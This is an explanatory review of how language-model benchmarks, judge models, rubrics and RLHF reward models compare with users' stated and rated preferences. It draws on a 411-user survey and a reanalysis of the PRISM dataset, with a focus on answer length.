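# What Users Say They Want from Language Models, and What Benchmarks and Reward Models Reward

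## How models are graded and trained, and three ways to learn what users want

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT is the best-known service built on one. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also use scores in training, where a model learns to produce answers that score well. Users want different things at different times, such as a quick fact, a thorough explanation, or an unusual idea for a birthday present, and the scores may not reflect what they want.

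*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chat models, gives two answers to the question of how to sleep better. The short answer is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The long answer has headings, a numbered list for tonight, and a bulleted list of daily habits. It also adds some further advice, such as getting morning light, getting up when unable to sleep, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists.

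Someone lying awake at two in the morning probably wants the single sentence. Visitors to a public leaderboard, who see both answers side by side, might well vote for the long one because it looks more thorough. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) stretches a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to forty-one words while adding very little. A reward model (a model that developers train on people's preferences so that it can score any answer) might give the highest score to a similarly padded version of the sleep sentence if long, technical-sounding answers did well in its training data. These verdicts are hypothetical, but each could happen. Choosing the padded answer looks like a mistake, but it is much less clear that either of the other two choices is wrong.

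### Answer keys, votes, judges and rubrics

The simplest way to grade a model is with an answer key. MMLU, a widely used test, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share that the model gets right. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) describes several ways to determine which option the model chose. The grader can take the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, compare the probabilities of the full option texts, or let the model write freely and check which option it arrives at. Only free writing resembles ordinary use, and the methods can give different answers. In the paper's example, a model picks helium from a list of options as the second most common element in the solar system, but writes "oxygen" when it answers in its own words.

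Sometimes a program can replace the answer key. If a user requests a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a few lines of code can check the letters but not whether the poem is good. Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody can write an answer key for holiday suggestions or a short story.

Graders can ask people to rate one answer on a scale, say from 1 to 5, or to compare two answers and pick the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the case for comparison to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a number on one thing alone. The best-known site for such comparisons is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. LMSYS (2024), the research group that built it, launched it in May 2023 so that any user could rate models on their own requests. A visitor types a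 request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes. According to Contrary Research, the site discards votes cast after it reveals the models' names. A public leaderboard then ranks the models. Each vote records which answer won, but not why or what the visitor wanted.

People are also slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore use judge models, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers in place of a person. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three formats, in which the judge chooses between two answers, scores a single answer, or gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item of a list.

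The judge's criteria come from its prompt. Lambert reproduces the one from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. Under that prompt, the judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, without letting length influence the verdict. These instructions conflict somewhat, because more detailed answers are usually longer. The criteria also stay the same whether or not the user wanted detail, unless the user said so in the question. Researchers check judge models mainly against human votes, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) calls an important reference for validating them, so a judge that matches the votes closely will presumably match their quirks as well.

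A rubric is a list of criteria, often with weights, against which a person or a judge model grades an answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some items on the rubric are hard rules that require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as leaving out unnecessary detail. Rubrics can also deduct points. Yang and colleagues use tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test owned by the legal-software company Harvey. Lawyers wrote criteria for these tasks that award points for substance, structure and style and deduct them for invented facts or irrelevant material.

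The weights in a rubric can decide which answer wins. Suppose a rubric for the sleep question gives 5 points for a regular schedule, 4 for the warning about caffeine, 3 for morning light, 3 for saying when to see a clinician, and 1 for being concise. The long answer earns 15 points and the short one 10. If the weight on concision rises from 1 to 7, the short answer wins by 16 to 15, even though the answers and the user are the same. Lambert reproduces a prompt for generating rubrics for science questions that treats concision as an optional criterion, to include where brevity is valued, so a person or a model has to decide where that is.

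With a rubric, anyone can check why an answer got its score, which is hard to do with votes. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* that checklists written by experts or models reflect what those experts or models consider appropriate, which may not be what users hoped for.

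### How preferences train a model

Grades also shape the next model. A language model trained only on internet text does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and other scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

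Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to respond in that form. Next they collect preference data by showing labellers two answers to the same request and asking which is better, often on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually keep only the winner and discard the strength of the preference. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The winner may be incorrect or even bad, because it only has to be better than the other answer.

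From these pairs developers train the reward model. They take a language model and alter its last stage so that it puts out a single number, the score $r$, for a request together with an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 1/1.37, which is 73%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

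Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the answers people chose a high probability of winning. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen answer, and training shifts the scores to reduce this penalty. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 point and about 1.31 if it trails by 1 point. Arena ranks models with a variant of the same formula that scores whole models instead of single answers.

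In the last step, the language model answers a large set of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a further constraint, this would also reinforce answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract a penalty from the score as the language model's answers become less like that copy's.

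This step can amplify a majority preference until the model rarely writes the answer the minority prefers. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers prefer the long sleep answer and 27 the short one. A well-fitted reward model scores the long answer 1 point higher, which accurately reflects the split. Suppose also that a language model starts out equally likely to write either answer, and let $\beta$ be the weight on the penalty for drift. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the model writes the long answer 73% of the time, matching the labellers. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. The reward model's scores still reflect the preferences of the 27 labellers, but users of the finished product may never see the answer those labellers liked. Adding "briefly, please" to a request can change the scores,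 because the reward model scores an answer together with the request, but a wish the user leaves unstated can't affect them in this way.

One variation, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Judge models can also supply the comparisons in place of labellers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while data from models are biased but not very noisy. Developers also turn rubric scores into rewards, and in mathematics, where a program can check the result, they train directly against the correct answer. Any of the grading methods can thus become a training target, and the model then learns to satisfy its criteria, including any that are slightly inaccurate.

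### What people say, how they rate, and what they do next

All of this takes for granted that somebody knows what users want. Researchers have roughly three kinds of evidence to go on.

One way to learn what users want is to ask them. A stated preference is what a person says they want from answers, in a survey, an instruction or a comment afterwards. Chat services also ask, through settings pages where users describe the answers they like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that people typically put these wishes in broad terms such as accurate, safe, concise or creative.

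Another way to learn what users want is to watch people grade answers. A rated preference is what a person rewards when scoring or choosing between actual answers. Economists call this revealed preference and have long known that it can differ from what people report. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions or what sounds respectable, while choices reflect the trade-offs of a particular situation. The economic term fits a little loosely here, because a shopper pays for a choice and lives with it, whereas a leaderboard voter pays nothing and may never use either answer.

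When the statement and the rating disagree, one possible explanation is that people lack insight into their own preferences. Psychologists have some grounds for this, since people asked why they made a choice often give a plausible theory of what should have mattered. Chen and colleagues set out other explanations. The researcher's measure of "informative" may not match what the person meant by the word. Averages over many people can produce or hide a match between statements and ratings. Or the preference may depend on the request, so that no single statement could sum it up. A developer has reason to trust ratings over surveys if people lack insight, but if the measure is off, the survey may have been fine.

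The remaining evidence comes from users' later messages in the conversation, which can be studied without interrupting them with a questionnaire. Li and colleagues argue that users seldom spell out their expectations in the first message, but reveal them later by clarifying, correcting or complaining. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort such replies into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, says that it is wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"

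Someone has to interpret these replies. A further question can mean that the answer fell short or that it was interesting. A user who leaves may be satisfied or fed up. Praise can also mislead, since a user may praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) defines dissatisfaction as an emotional reaction to an answer that seems to miss the user's intent, preferences or needs. The text of the user's next message is only a sign of that reaction. The study therefore uses users' own reports of dissatisfaction as the ground truth for testing its detection methods, so it still relies on stated evidence.

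One person can easily give all three kinds of evidence about the same answer. She might say in a survey that she likes concise answers, then pick the longer of the two sleep answers. That choice alone would count in favor of length. But then she writes, "OK, but which of these should I do tonight?" Perhaps she wanted the long answer's content at the short answer's length, or perhaps reassurance first and then an instruction.

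What a user wants also depends on her intent, which in this literature means the purpose for which she uses a model, such as asking for advice, editing text or solving a specialist problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, asked users to choose for each intent between detailed and concise answers, between factual and creative ones, and between professional knowledge and common sense. The same question can call for different answers. A nurse preparing a leaflet may ask how to sleep better and want clinical detail, while a novelist with an insomniac character may ask the same question and want a creative answer that no clinic would recommend.

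The three contrasts cause different problems for the grading methods. Length affects nearly all of them, because any answer can be longer or shorter and graders can seldom tell from the request which the user would prefer. Whether an answer is factual or creative largely determines whether an answer key can exist. The contrast between professional knowledge and common sense affects who is qualified to grade. Practising lawyers can judge a legal brief, but it is hard to say who would be an expert on a quarrel with a neighbour. Test-makers who need an answer key will tend to collect factual questions from established subjects, because those have keys. Whether the resulting score still measures what it is named for is a question of construct validity.

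## A survey of 411 users on length, creativity and expertise

Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the University of Montreal, released their survey in January 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared. It is an early source for the claim that tests and training rewards favour answers users did not ask for. They wrote only that expectations vary greatly with the purpose and "might not always align with the current evaluation standards". They collected data on users but did not measure any benchmark or reward model.

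### Seven intents from fifty conversations

The group began with a scheme from earlier researchers, who had sorted conversations with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by what the user was trying to do. Two people had checked the categories against 30 stretches of conversation. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), the same group's next project, lists the five categories as information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure. Because Bing Chat was mainly a search tool, the scheme could miss much of what people do with a general assistant.

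Wang and colleagues drew 50 English conversations at random from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension. Three annotators each labelled ten of them alone and then discussed their differences. They labelled the next twenty together and the last twenty separately, then agreed on a final scheme of seven intents. Four are information retrieval, solving problems in specialized areas, text assistance (summarizing, translating, revising and so on) and leisure. The other three are new: asking for advice, seeking creativity, and use through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model without a chat window. The annotators also removed the "learning" category. They counted a request for information the model could give directly as information retrieval, and one that called for inference as problem solving.

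Fifty conversations is a small sample. Even if it were random, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a purpose behind one conversation in fifty. People choose which conversations to share, and presumably share funny or impressive ones more often than dull ones. Wang and colleagues defend the scheme by noting that no survey respondent named a valid further purpose under "Others". That is fairly weak support, because the categories are broad and respondents will usually tick the nearest one.

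Some of the categories also overlap. The questionnaire listed trip recommendations under leisure and travel plans under advice, so a person thinking about a weekend in Lisbon could have answered under either. API use is a way of reaching a model for any purpose, such as translating contracts or brainstorming slogans. The group's next benchmark drops the API category and keeps the other six.

### Twenty-one forced choices

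The questionnaire had twelve questions and took five to ten minutes. Three questions, on length, creativity and expertise, asked respondents to choose between two options for each of the seven intents, making 21 choices in all. For creativity, the options were answers "based on facts" and answers "based on creations". Another item told respondents to select B so that the researchers could discard people who weren't reading, and all 411 respondents passed it.

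Of the 411 users, 297 filled in the Chinese version of the survey and 114 the English one. Wang and colleagues shared the Chinese version through Moments, the feed of the messaging app WeChat. They shared the English version through Moments, X and a graduate programme for international students in China. About half of those who took the English version and 42% of those who took the Chinese one used language models every day.

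For leisure, more than 60% of respondents in each language group chose concise answers over detailed ones. Less than 40% wanted factual answers for each of advice, text assistance, leisure and creativity. Specialist problems and API use were the only intents for which more than half of each group wanted professional knowledge.

Wang and colleagues plotted the shares on radar charts and gave mostly thresholds in the text, so the exact percentages are hard to recover, but the thresholds are still informative. If the respondents were random samples, a share of 40% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the 114 English respondents and about 6 for the 297 Chinese respondents. A view held by fewer than 40% of either sample would therefore very likely be a minority view in the wider group as well. A view held by just over 50% of the English sample could easily be a minority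 view too.

### What the authors concluded

Wang and colleagues wrote that the leisure result appears to contradict reward methods that encourage longer answers. Their only reference for this is AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers. AlpacaEval grades finished models rather than training them, although a developer could train towards it. Later in the paper, they add that evaluators such as GPT-4 tend to favour longer text, citing other researchers' work. Their evidence about scoring therefore comes from other studies and describes a general tendency, which nobody had checked for film recommendations.

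The contradiction also concerns only one of the seven intents, leisure, which far fewer respondents had tried than advice or creativity. An evaluator that favours detailed answers could suit people with specialist problems but annoy people who want a film recommendation for the evening. A researcher could test the claim directly by collecting leisure requests, writing a concise and a detailed answer to each, and comparing users' choices with the evaluator's scores. Wang and colleagues had no such answers or scores, so their result is a reason to run this test but can't replace it.

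Wang and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from the contrast between factual and creative answers. They thought the demand for creative answers matched researchers' interest in what models can do creatively, and cited two papers on the subject. Elsewhere, though, they complain that existing benchmarks tend to overlook personal, creative and leisure uses. If that is right, users' wants match a research interest but not the benchmarks, which affect how developers build models more than papers about creativity do, since those papers aren't used to grade or train them.

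On expertise, they concluded that evaluations partly reflect what users want. Test suites include both professional exams and common-sense questions, but tend to emphasize the exams, which they called a possible imbalance. This is the easiest of the three comparisons to check, because anyone can look up which tests a developer reports. The imbalance may not be a fault, though. If models already handle everyday questions well, testing them on those questions would show little difference between models, and exam questions might be more useful even to a buyer who never asks one.

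Respondents probably also meant something different by "common sense" than what the benchmarks test. The common-sense benchmarks that Wang and colleagues name include HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short description, and WinoGrande, in which it works out what a pronoun refers to. A respondent who wanted common sense in advice about a gift was probably not asking for a model that is better at interpreting pronouns. Using HellaSwag more would correct the imbalance on paper but might not help that person.

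### Answers from people who had never asked

A more basic problem than the sample size is that the survey seems to have counted people's opinions about intents they had never tried. When Wang and colleagues asked how satisfied people were, they let respondents choose "N/A" for any intent they had not tried, and excluded those replies. The three questions about answer types list no such option. Only about 40% of respondents had used a model for creativity or advice, considerably fewer had used one for leisure, and seven of the Chinese respondents had never used one at all. Unless the researchers removed such opinions without mentioning it, most of the people who said that leisure answers need to be concise had never asked a model for one.

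Respondents who hadn't tried a chatbot were describing what they imagine one should do, though their expectations may still be sensible. Even the experienced users weren't shown sample answers, so one person may have pictured a "detailed" film recommendation as three sentences about the plot, and another as a page with headings.

The two-way choices also didn't let respondents say they wanted both. The odd result is for text assistance, where fewer than 40% wanted help "based on facts", even though a translation or summary is useless if it departs from the original. Respondents may have been thinking of emails and speeches, where the model has to make something up, and chosen "based on creations" because the text would be new. In that case, the result is weak evidence of whether they would tolerate errors.

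Wang and colleagues also asked which tools would help in each situation, and the answers suggest that many respondents did want facts. Web browsing got 49% of votes for advice, 50% for leisure and 47% for creativity, compared with 41% for text assistance and 39% for specialist problems. People may browse for inspiration as well as for facts, but someone who picked "based on creations" for gift ideas could consistently want the model to look up prices and check that an item is still sold. In the first three situations, more than half of respondents also wanted personalization, which neither "factual" nor "creative" describes very well.

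Wang and colleagues recruited mainly through the social media accounts of graduate students and professors. They acknowledge that their respondents were probably more educated than most users and more interested in language models. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Graduate students might want expert knowledge more often than others. Daily users might have less patience with long answers, or they might have learned to skim them.

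Comparing the English and Chinese versions of the survey also can't establish how well the findings apply outside China. Internet addresses in China accounted for 66 of the 114 English responses and 291 of the 297 Chinese ones, or 87% of the whole sample. When the two groups agree, as they do on leisure, the agreement is mostly between people in China answering in different languages.

### Users who wanted creativity and complained about errors

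Wang and colleagues also asked which aspects of existing systems most needed work. The top three concerns, each chosen by more than half of respondents, were hallucination (stating false things as fact), the handling of long texts, and the handling of images or other media. The concern about hallucination is in some tension with the survey's headline finding that, for four of the seven intents, most respondents chose "creations" over "facts".

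These results can both be true because respondents named their concerns for the system as a whole but chose answer types separately for each intent. The same person may want free invention in a birthday poem but none in an answer to a history question. Information retrieval, where invention does the most obvious harm, was also one of the three most common uses. Counting "four of seven intents" gives leisure and information retrieval equal weight, even though respondents did not use the system equally for both.

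Something similar holds for expertise. Seven Chinese respondents added usable comments about what needed improving, and Wang and colleagues classed three as complaints about a lack of professionalism. One said that the system "talks nonsense" when asked for more professional detail. Another called it basically unhelpful in specialized fields, and a third found the answers so general that a search engine could have supplied them. Three comments from 411 people are too few to establish how common the complaint was, but they fit the satisfaction ratings. Only about 58% of the Chinese users who brought specialist problems to a model were satisfied, compared with more than 80% for text assistance.

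This makes the "possible imbalance" in favour of professional exams harder to interpret. Most intents may call for common sense, but the users who need expertise may be the ones models were serving badly. A developer who read only the shares for each intent would test expertise less, but might test it more after reading the complaints, perhaps with questions closer to real professional work than exam questions are.

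### What later surveys found about length

There are no exact replications, because later researchers have mostly asked different questions of different people. The closest study on length is *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, chatted for ten to fifteen minutes with one of six models, and an automated interviewer built on GPT-4o asked them about it right afterwards. The researchers kept 1,206 sessions from December 2024 and January 2025. In an average session, the model wrote about 2,300 words and the participant wrote 109.

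Participants complained about long answers, and the researchers report a strong preference for concise ones. "The bot talks too much", one participant said. Others asked for more personalized and detailed answers. Unlike the 2024 respondents, these participants were reacting to actual text, and they had chosen their own topics, so the preference for brevity does not seem limited to leisure use or to people imagining a chatbot.

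Despite the wish for brevity, the briefest model did not get better ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the least and had the lowest score for general impressions, 1.68 out of 3, based on interview answers that another language model had converted into numbers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the most and had the lowest rating when the interviewer asked participants for a number, 4.38 out of 5. The six models differed in many ways besides length, so neither result shows the effect of length.

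The same study is a warning about surveys in general. Across all six models, participants' spoken-style comments scored a mediocre 1.97 out of 3 for general impressions, but the ratings they gave in the same interview averaged 4.58 out of 5. If the format of a question can change the results this much within one interview, a choice between two imaginary answers deserves some caution.

For health questions, by contrast, users seem to prefer longer answers. In one of the studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), eleven participants used AI systems to ask about health. They were more likely to scan the longer answers for relevant parts than to read them through, but when the researchers probed, they tended to say that they valued longer, more comprehensive answers. The sample is too small to support a percentage, but the pattern is plausible, since someone with a worrying symptom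 may want a comprehensive answer and then look for the parts that apply to them. It also fits Wang and colleagues' broader point that the right length depends on the purpose.

People choose longer responses more often than the complaints suggest. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, and that only 9% of users prefer shorter ones. Stated preferences were still related to ratings in the data behind *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), where people who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

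### What later surveys found about facts and expertise

Later work suggests that users' concern about facts depends on the stakes as well as the kind of task. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,000 AI users in the United States. Most verified a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting the sources. In a separate experiment, 5,151 participants saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, most with some indication of the model's confidence or its sources. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the indication.

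The 2024 questionnaire could not capture stakes of this kind because respondents had to give a single answer for advice, a category that covered career development, personal counselling and gift recommendations. Someone might check every claim about a change of career but care much less about facts in a list of gift ideas. The later results can't overturn the 2024 shares, because checking answers is not the same as choosing facts over creativity. But they make it risky to assume that respondents who chose creativity for advice didn't care about facts.

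In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when an open-ended question asked them to instruct a model how to behave. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset that combines a survey with rated conversations. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, while 9% asked for creativity or curiosity.

The question partly explains the result, because it asked for principles that the model should follow "no matter what task you ask it to perform", and truthfulness fits that description more naturally than creativity. It also asked how the model should adapt to different contexts, such as storytelling, and some people asked for different behaviour in professional and casual settings. A person could sensibly give both these answers and those of the 2024 respondents, who were judging one intent at a time rather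 than writing general rules. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people meant different things by truth. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted all sides of a question, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought models suppressed.

Hallucination was still a common worry in December 2025, when the AI company Anthropic invited users of its Claude models to be interviewed by a version of Claude. 80,508 people took part. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common concern is unreliability, which includes hallucinations and fake citations, at 26.7%. That is about half the share who ticked hallucination in 2024, but it doesn't show that people worry less, because the questions were asked differently. The 2024 respondents picked from a short list of faults, while Anthropic's interviewees had to bring up the subject themselves and could talk about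 jobs or the economy instead.

None of these later studies repeats the choice between professional knowledge and common sense, so the 2024 survey's findings on it are still based only on its own 411 respondents. The closest evidence comes from the Mechanical Turk interviews, in which people generally praised the models' understanding but doubted their ability to handle complex topics. One participant said the model had struggled with harder questions and when they "needed nuanced advice". That remark would count as advice in the 2024 survey, an intent for which professional knowledge did not reach a majority in both language groups.

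## The PRISM dataset: the same people's stated priorities and ratings compared

Wang and colleagues asked people what kind of answers they wanted but showed them none, so nobody could check whether the respondents would have picked what they asked for. PRISM, the dataset that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale drew on, allows that check. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers about their priorities, then had them rate real answers to their own messages (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The participants included samples matched to the British and American censuses. Sessions averaged 70 minutes.

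In the survey, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software recorded each position as a number from 0 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Other sliders covered helpfulness, good writing, safety, a range of viewpoints, creativity, and fit with the participant's own values. No slider covered length. Most people put several sliders close to the top. The average scores were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality, 70 for creativity, and 54 for fit with the participant's own values.

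The participants then held about six conversations each: two on anything they liked, two on something connected with their values, and two on a controversial topic. Up to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. Participants scored each answer on another slider, from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model that scored highest. Afterwards they rated the highest-scoring answer on the attributes from the survey, marked how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and wrote feedback in their own words.

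Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the survey priorities and these later judgements. They suggested that someone who cares about safety may never raise a topic where it matters, may find none of the answers safe, or may simply enjoy talking to a provocative model in a one-off experiment. Because the priorities and the judgements were both self-reports, comparing them couldn't show which qualities earned an answer a higher score. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reanalysed the scores to identify those qualities.

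### Comparing answers to the same message

Chen and colleagues compared only answers that one participant had rated side by side, in reply to the same message. They had 29,347 such answers from 1,396 people. Pooling everyone's scores would confuse people's preferences with their habits, because some people score generously and some ask easy questions.

They first computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven stood in for the attributes in the survey. For example, a program counted numbers and capitalized words for factuality, and cautious phrases such as "be careful" for safety. For helpfulness, it measured how close the answer was in meaning to the participant's message. The other five features covered things the survey had not asked about: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

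The next step removes each conversation's average. Suppose a participant scores three answers 80, 60 and 40, and they are 70, 50 and 30 words long. Relative to the average, the scores become +20, 0 and −20, and so do the word counts. A harsher participant who gave the same answers 50, 30 and 10 would produce identical figures, so harshness drops out. (The study used the logarithm of the word count, which treats going from 30 words to 60 as the same step as going from 60 to 120.) Chen and colleagues then divided each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it typically varies, so that they could compare features as different as length and tone. Finally they fitted an equation of this form:

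$$\text{score} = \text{conversation} + \text{model} + \text{position} + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{12} x_{12} + \text{error}$$

Each $x$ is a feature, and its weight $\beta$ is the number of points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in that feature. The equation controls for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Points per standard deviation | Survey attribute it stands for |
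|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | none |
| Relevance to the message | 3.69 | helpfulness |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | none |
| Absence of defects such as repetition | 1.58 | good writing |
| Cautious phrases | 0.05 | safety |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | none |

The largest weight thus belongs to a feature that was not in the survey. That weight is still fairly modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Which model wrote an answer and where the answer appeared together account for about 20% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding all twelve features raises that to about 26%, so the equation still omits most of what made people prefer one answer to another.

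Longer answers tended to score higher even after the equation adjusted for each model's average popularity. The same was true in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model and length had a weight of 1.84. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be explained just by better models writing more. But no one tested whether lengthening an answer changed its score, and longer answers may have scored higher because they contained something useful.

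A more serious limit is that Kirk and colleagues told the models to "Limit your answers to around 50 words", to reduce fatigue and keep length from distorting the ratings. The median answer was 57 words, and a hard cap on output cut off about one answer in eight mid-sentence. The weight of 5.56 therefore mostly describes the difference between a very short answer and a short one. Someone who prefers 60 words to 30 could still dislike 600. The Mechanical Turk users who complained that the bot talked too much had received about 2,300 words per session. PRISM provides almost no evidence about answers like the long one on sleep. Public leaderboard votes are better evidence on those, because models there can write answers of any length.

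### Priorities that predicted nothing until the measure changed

If stated priorities guide ratings, people who say that factuality matters should reward factual answers more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues let each weight depend on the participant. If $S$ is how highly someone ranks an attribute relative to her other priorities, her personal weight on the matching feature becomes

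$$\beta + \gamma S$$

and $\gamma$ measures how far the statement carries over into the scores. They used relative priorities because so many people had rated nearly everything important. A person who gives every attribute 90 has told the researchers little about which one she would give up.

Averaged over the seven attributes, $\gamma$ was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so this one is indistinguishable from zero. Even if the effect were real, it would be tiny. The only hint of a link was that people who ranked helpfulness highly gave relevance somewhat more weight, but with seven attributes tested, one result that strong could easily be luck. Readers' stated tastes in fiction have been similarly poor guides to the passages they choose.

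A program that counts numbers and capitalized words can't distinguish a correct date from an invented one. Participants' own judgements of how factual the winning answer was had almost no relation to that count (a standardized association of 0.01) and a somewhat closer relation to length (0.09). Only two of the seven stand-ins, the ones for good writing and for a range of viewpoints, clearly tracked the perceptions they were supposed to represent. A failure to predict weights on the other five may therefore reflect the program's poor measurement more than people not knowing what they like.

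So Chen and colleagues built a second measure from human judgements. They took a random half of the participants and averaged their ratings of each model's winning answers for factuality, safety, creativity and other qualities to give each model a profile. They then tested the other half's priorities against these profiles. With this measure, $\gamma$ averaged 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23. For example, people who ranked safety highly gave higher scores to models that the first half had rated as safe.

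Chen and colleagues tested whether that result arose only because the profiles captured general quality, since models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on all of them. If so, pairing each priority with the profile for a different attribute shouldn't change the average much, but it fell to −0.06. When they kept the correct pairs but removed each model's overall quality, the average was 0.29, still well above zero.

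Each profile describes a model, though, rather than a particular answer. The result shows that people who care about safety tend to prefer models that have seemed safe to others, but not that they noticed anything safe about the answer they were rating. The effect is also small, at less than one point on a 100-point scale for a typical difference in priorities and profiles. It was weakest for creativity and for fit with one's own values, where the separate estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Participants disagreed a good deal about how much these two attributes mattered, so a developer would especially want the survey to be informative about them.

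### People who asked for shorter answers

The survey had no slider for length, but participants mentioned it in their written feedback. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to detect such comments, and found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24%. The true shares are probably a good deal higher, because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent coder found in a sample of the feedback. Most of the missed requests were indirect, such as a wish for more examples.

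These requests did predict ratings. For each conversation, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the same person's other conversations that included a request for brevity, minus the share that included a request for length. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference lowers the weight on length by 0.78 points, from 5.56 to 4.78. So a person who asks for brevity more than most is still likely to score the longer answer higher.

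However, one standard deviation is a small difference here, about one extra request for brevity in eight conversations. By the same estimate, someone who asked for brevity in one of five other conversations would have a weight of about 4.3, and someone who asked for it in all five would have a weight close to zero. Hardly anybody asked that consistently, so the last figure extrapolates far beyond most of the data, but it suggests that someone who did might really have been indifferent to length.

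People can ask for brevity and still rate the longer answer higher without being inconsistent. A complaint about one rambling reply doesn't imply a general preference for shorter ones. One participant wanted models to "Keep responses brief and expands only when prompted", but could reasonably prefer sixty words to thirty, since both are brief. If the models had written freely, the same requests might have gone with a much larger drop in the preference for longer answers.

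The relative priorities from the survey, by contrast, did not detectably predict how much weight a person put on length. Someone who wants to know how long an answer should be apparently has to ask the user about length rather than infer it from how much the user values factuality or helpfulness.

### How little personal information adds

Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers a participant would score higher in held-out conversations. An equation with the same weights for everybody got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding the person's survey priorities brought no detectable improvement, and adding demographic information made the predictions worse. The most helpful personal information was the comments on length and format in the person's other conversations, which raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770.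 A more flexible equation without any personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

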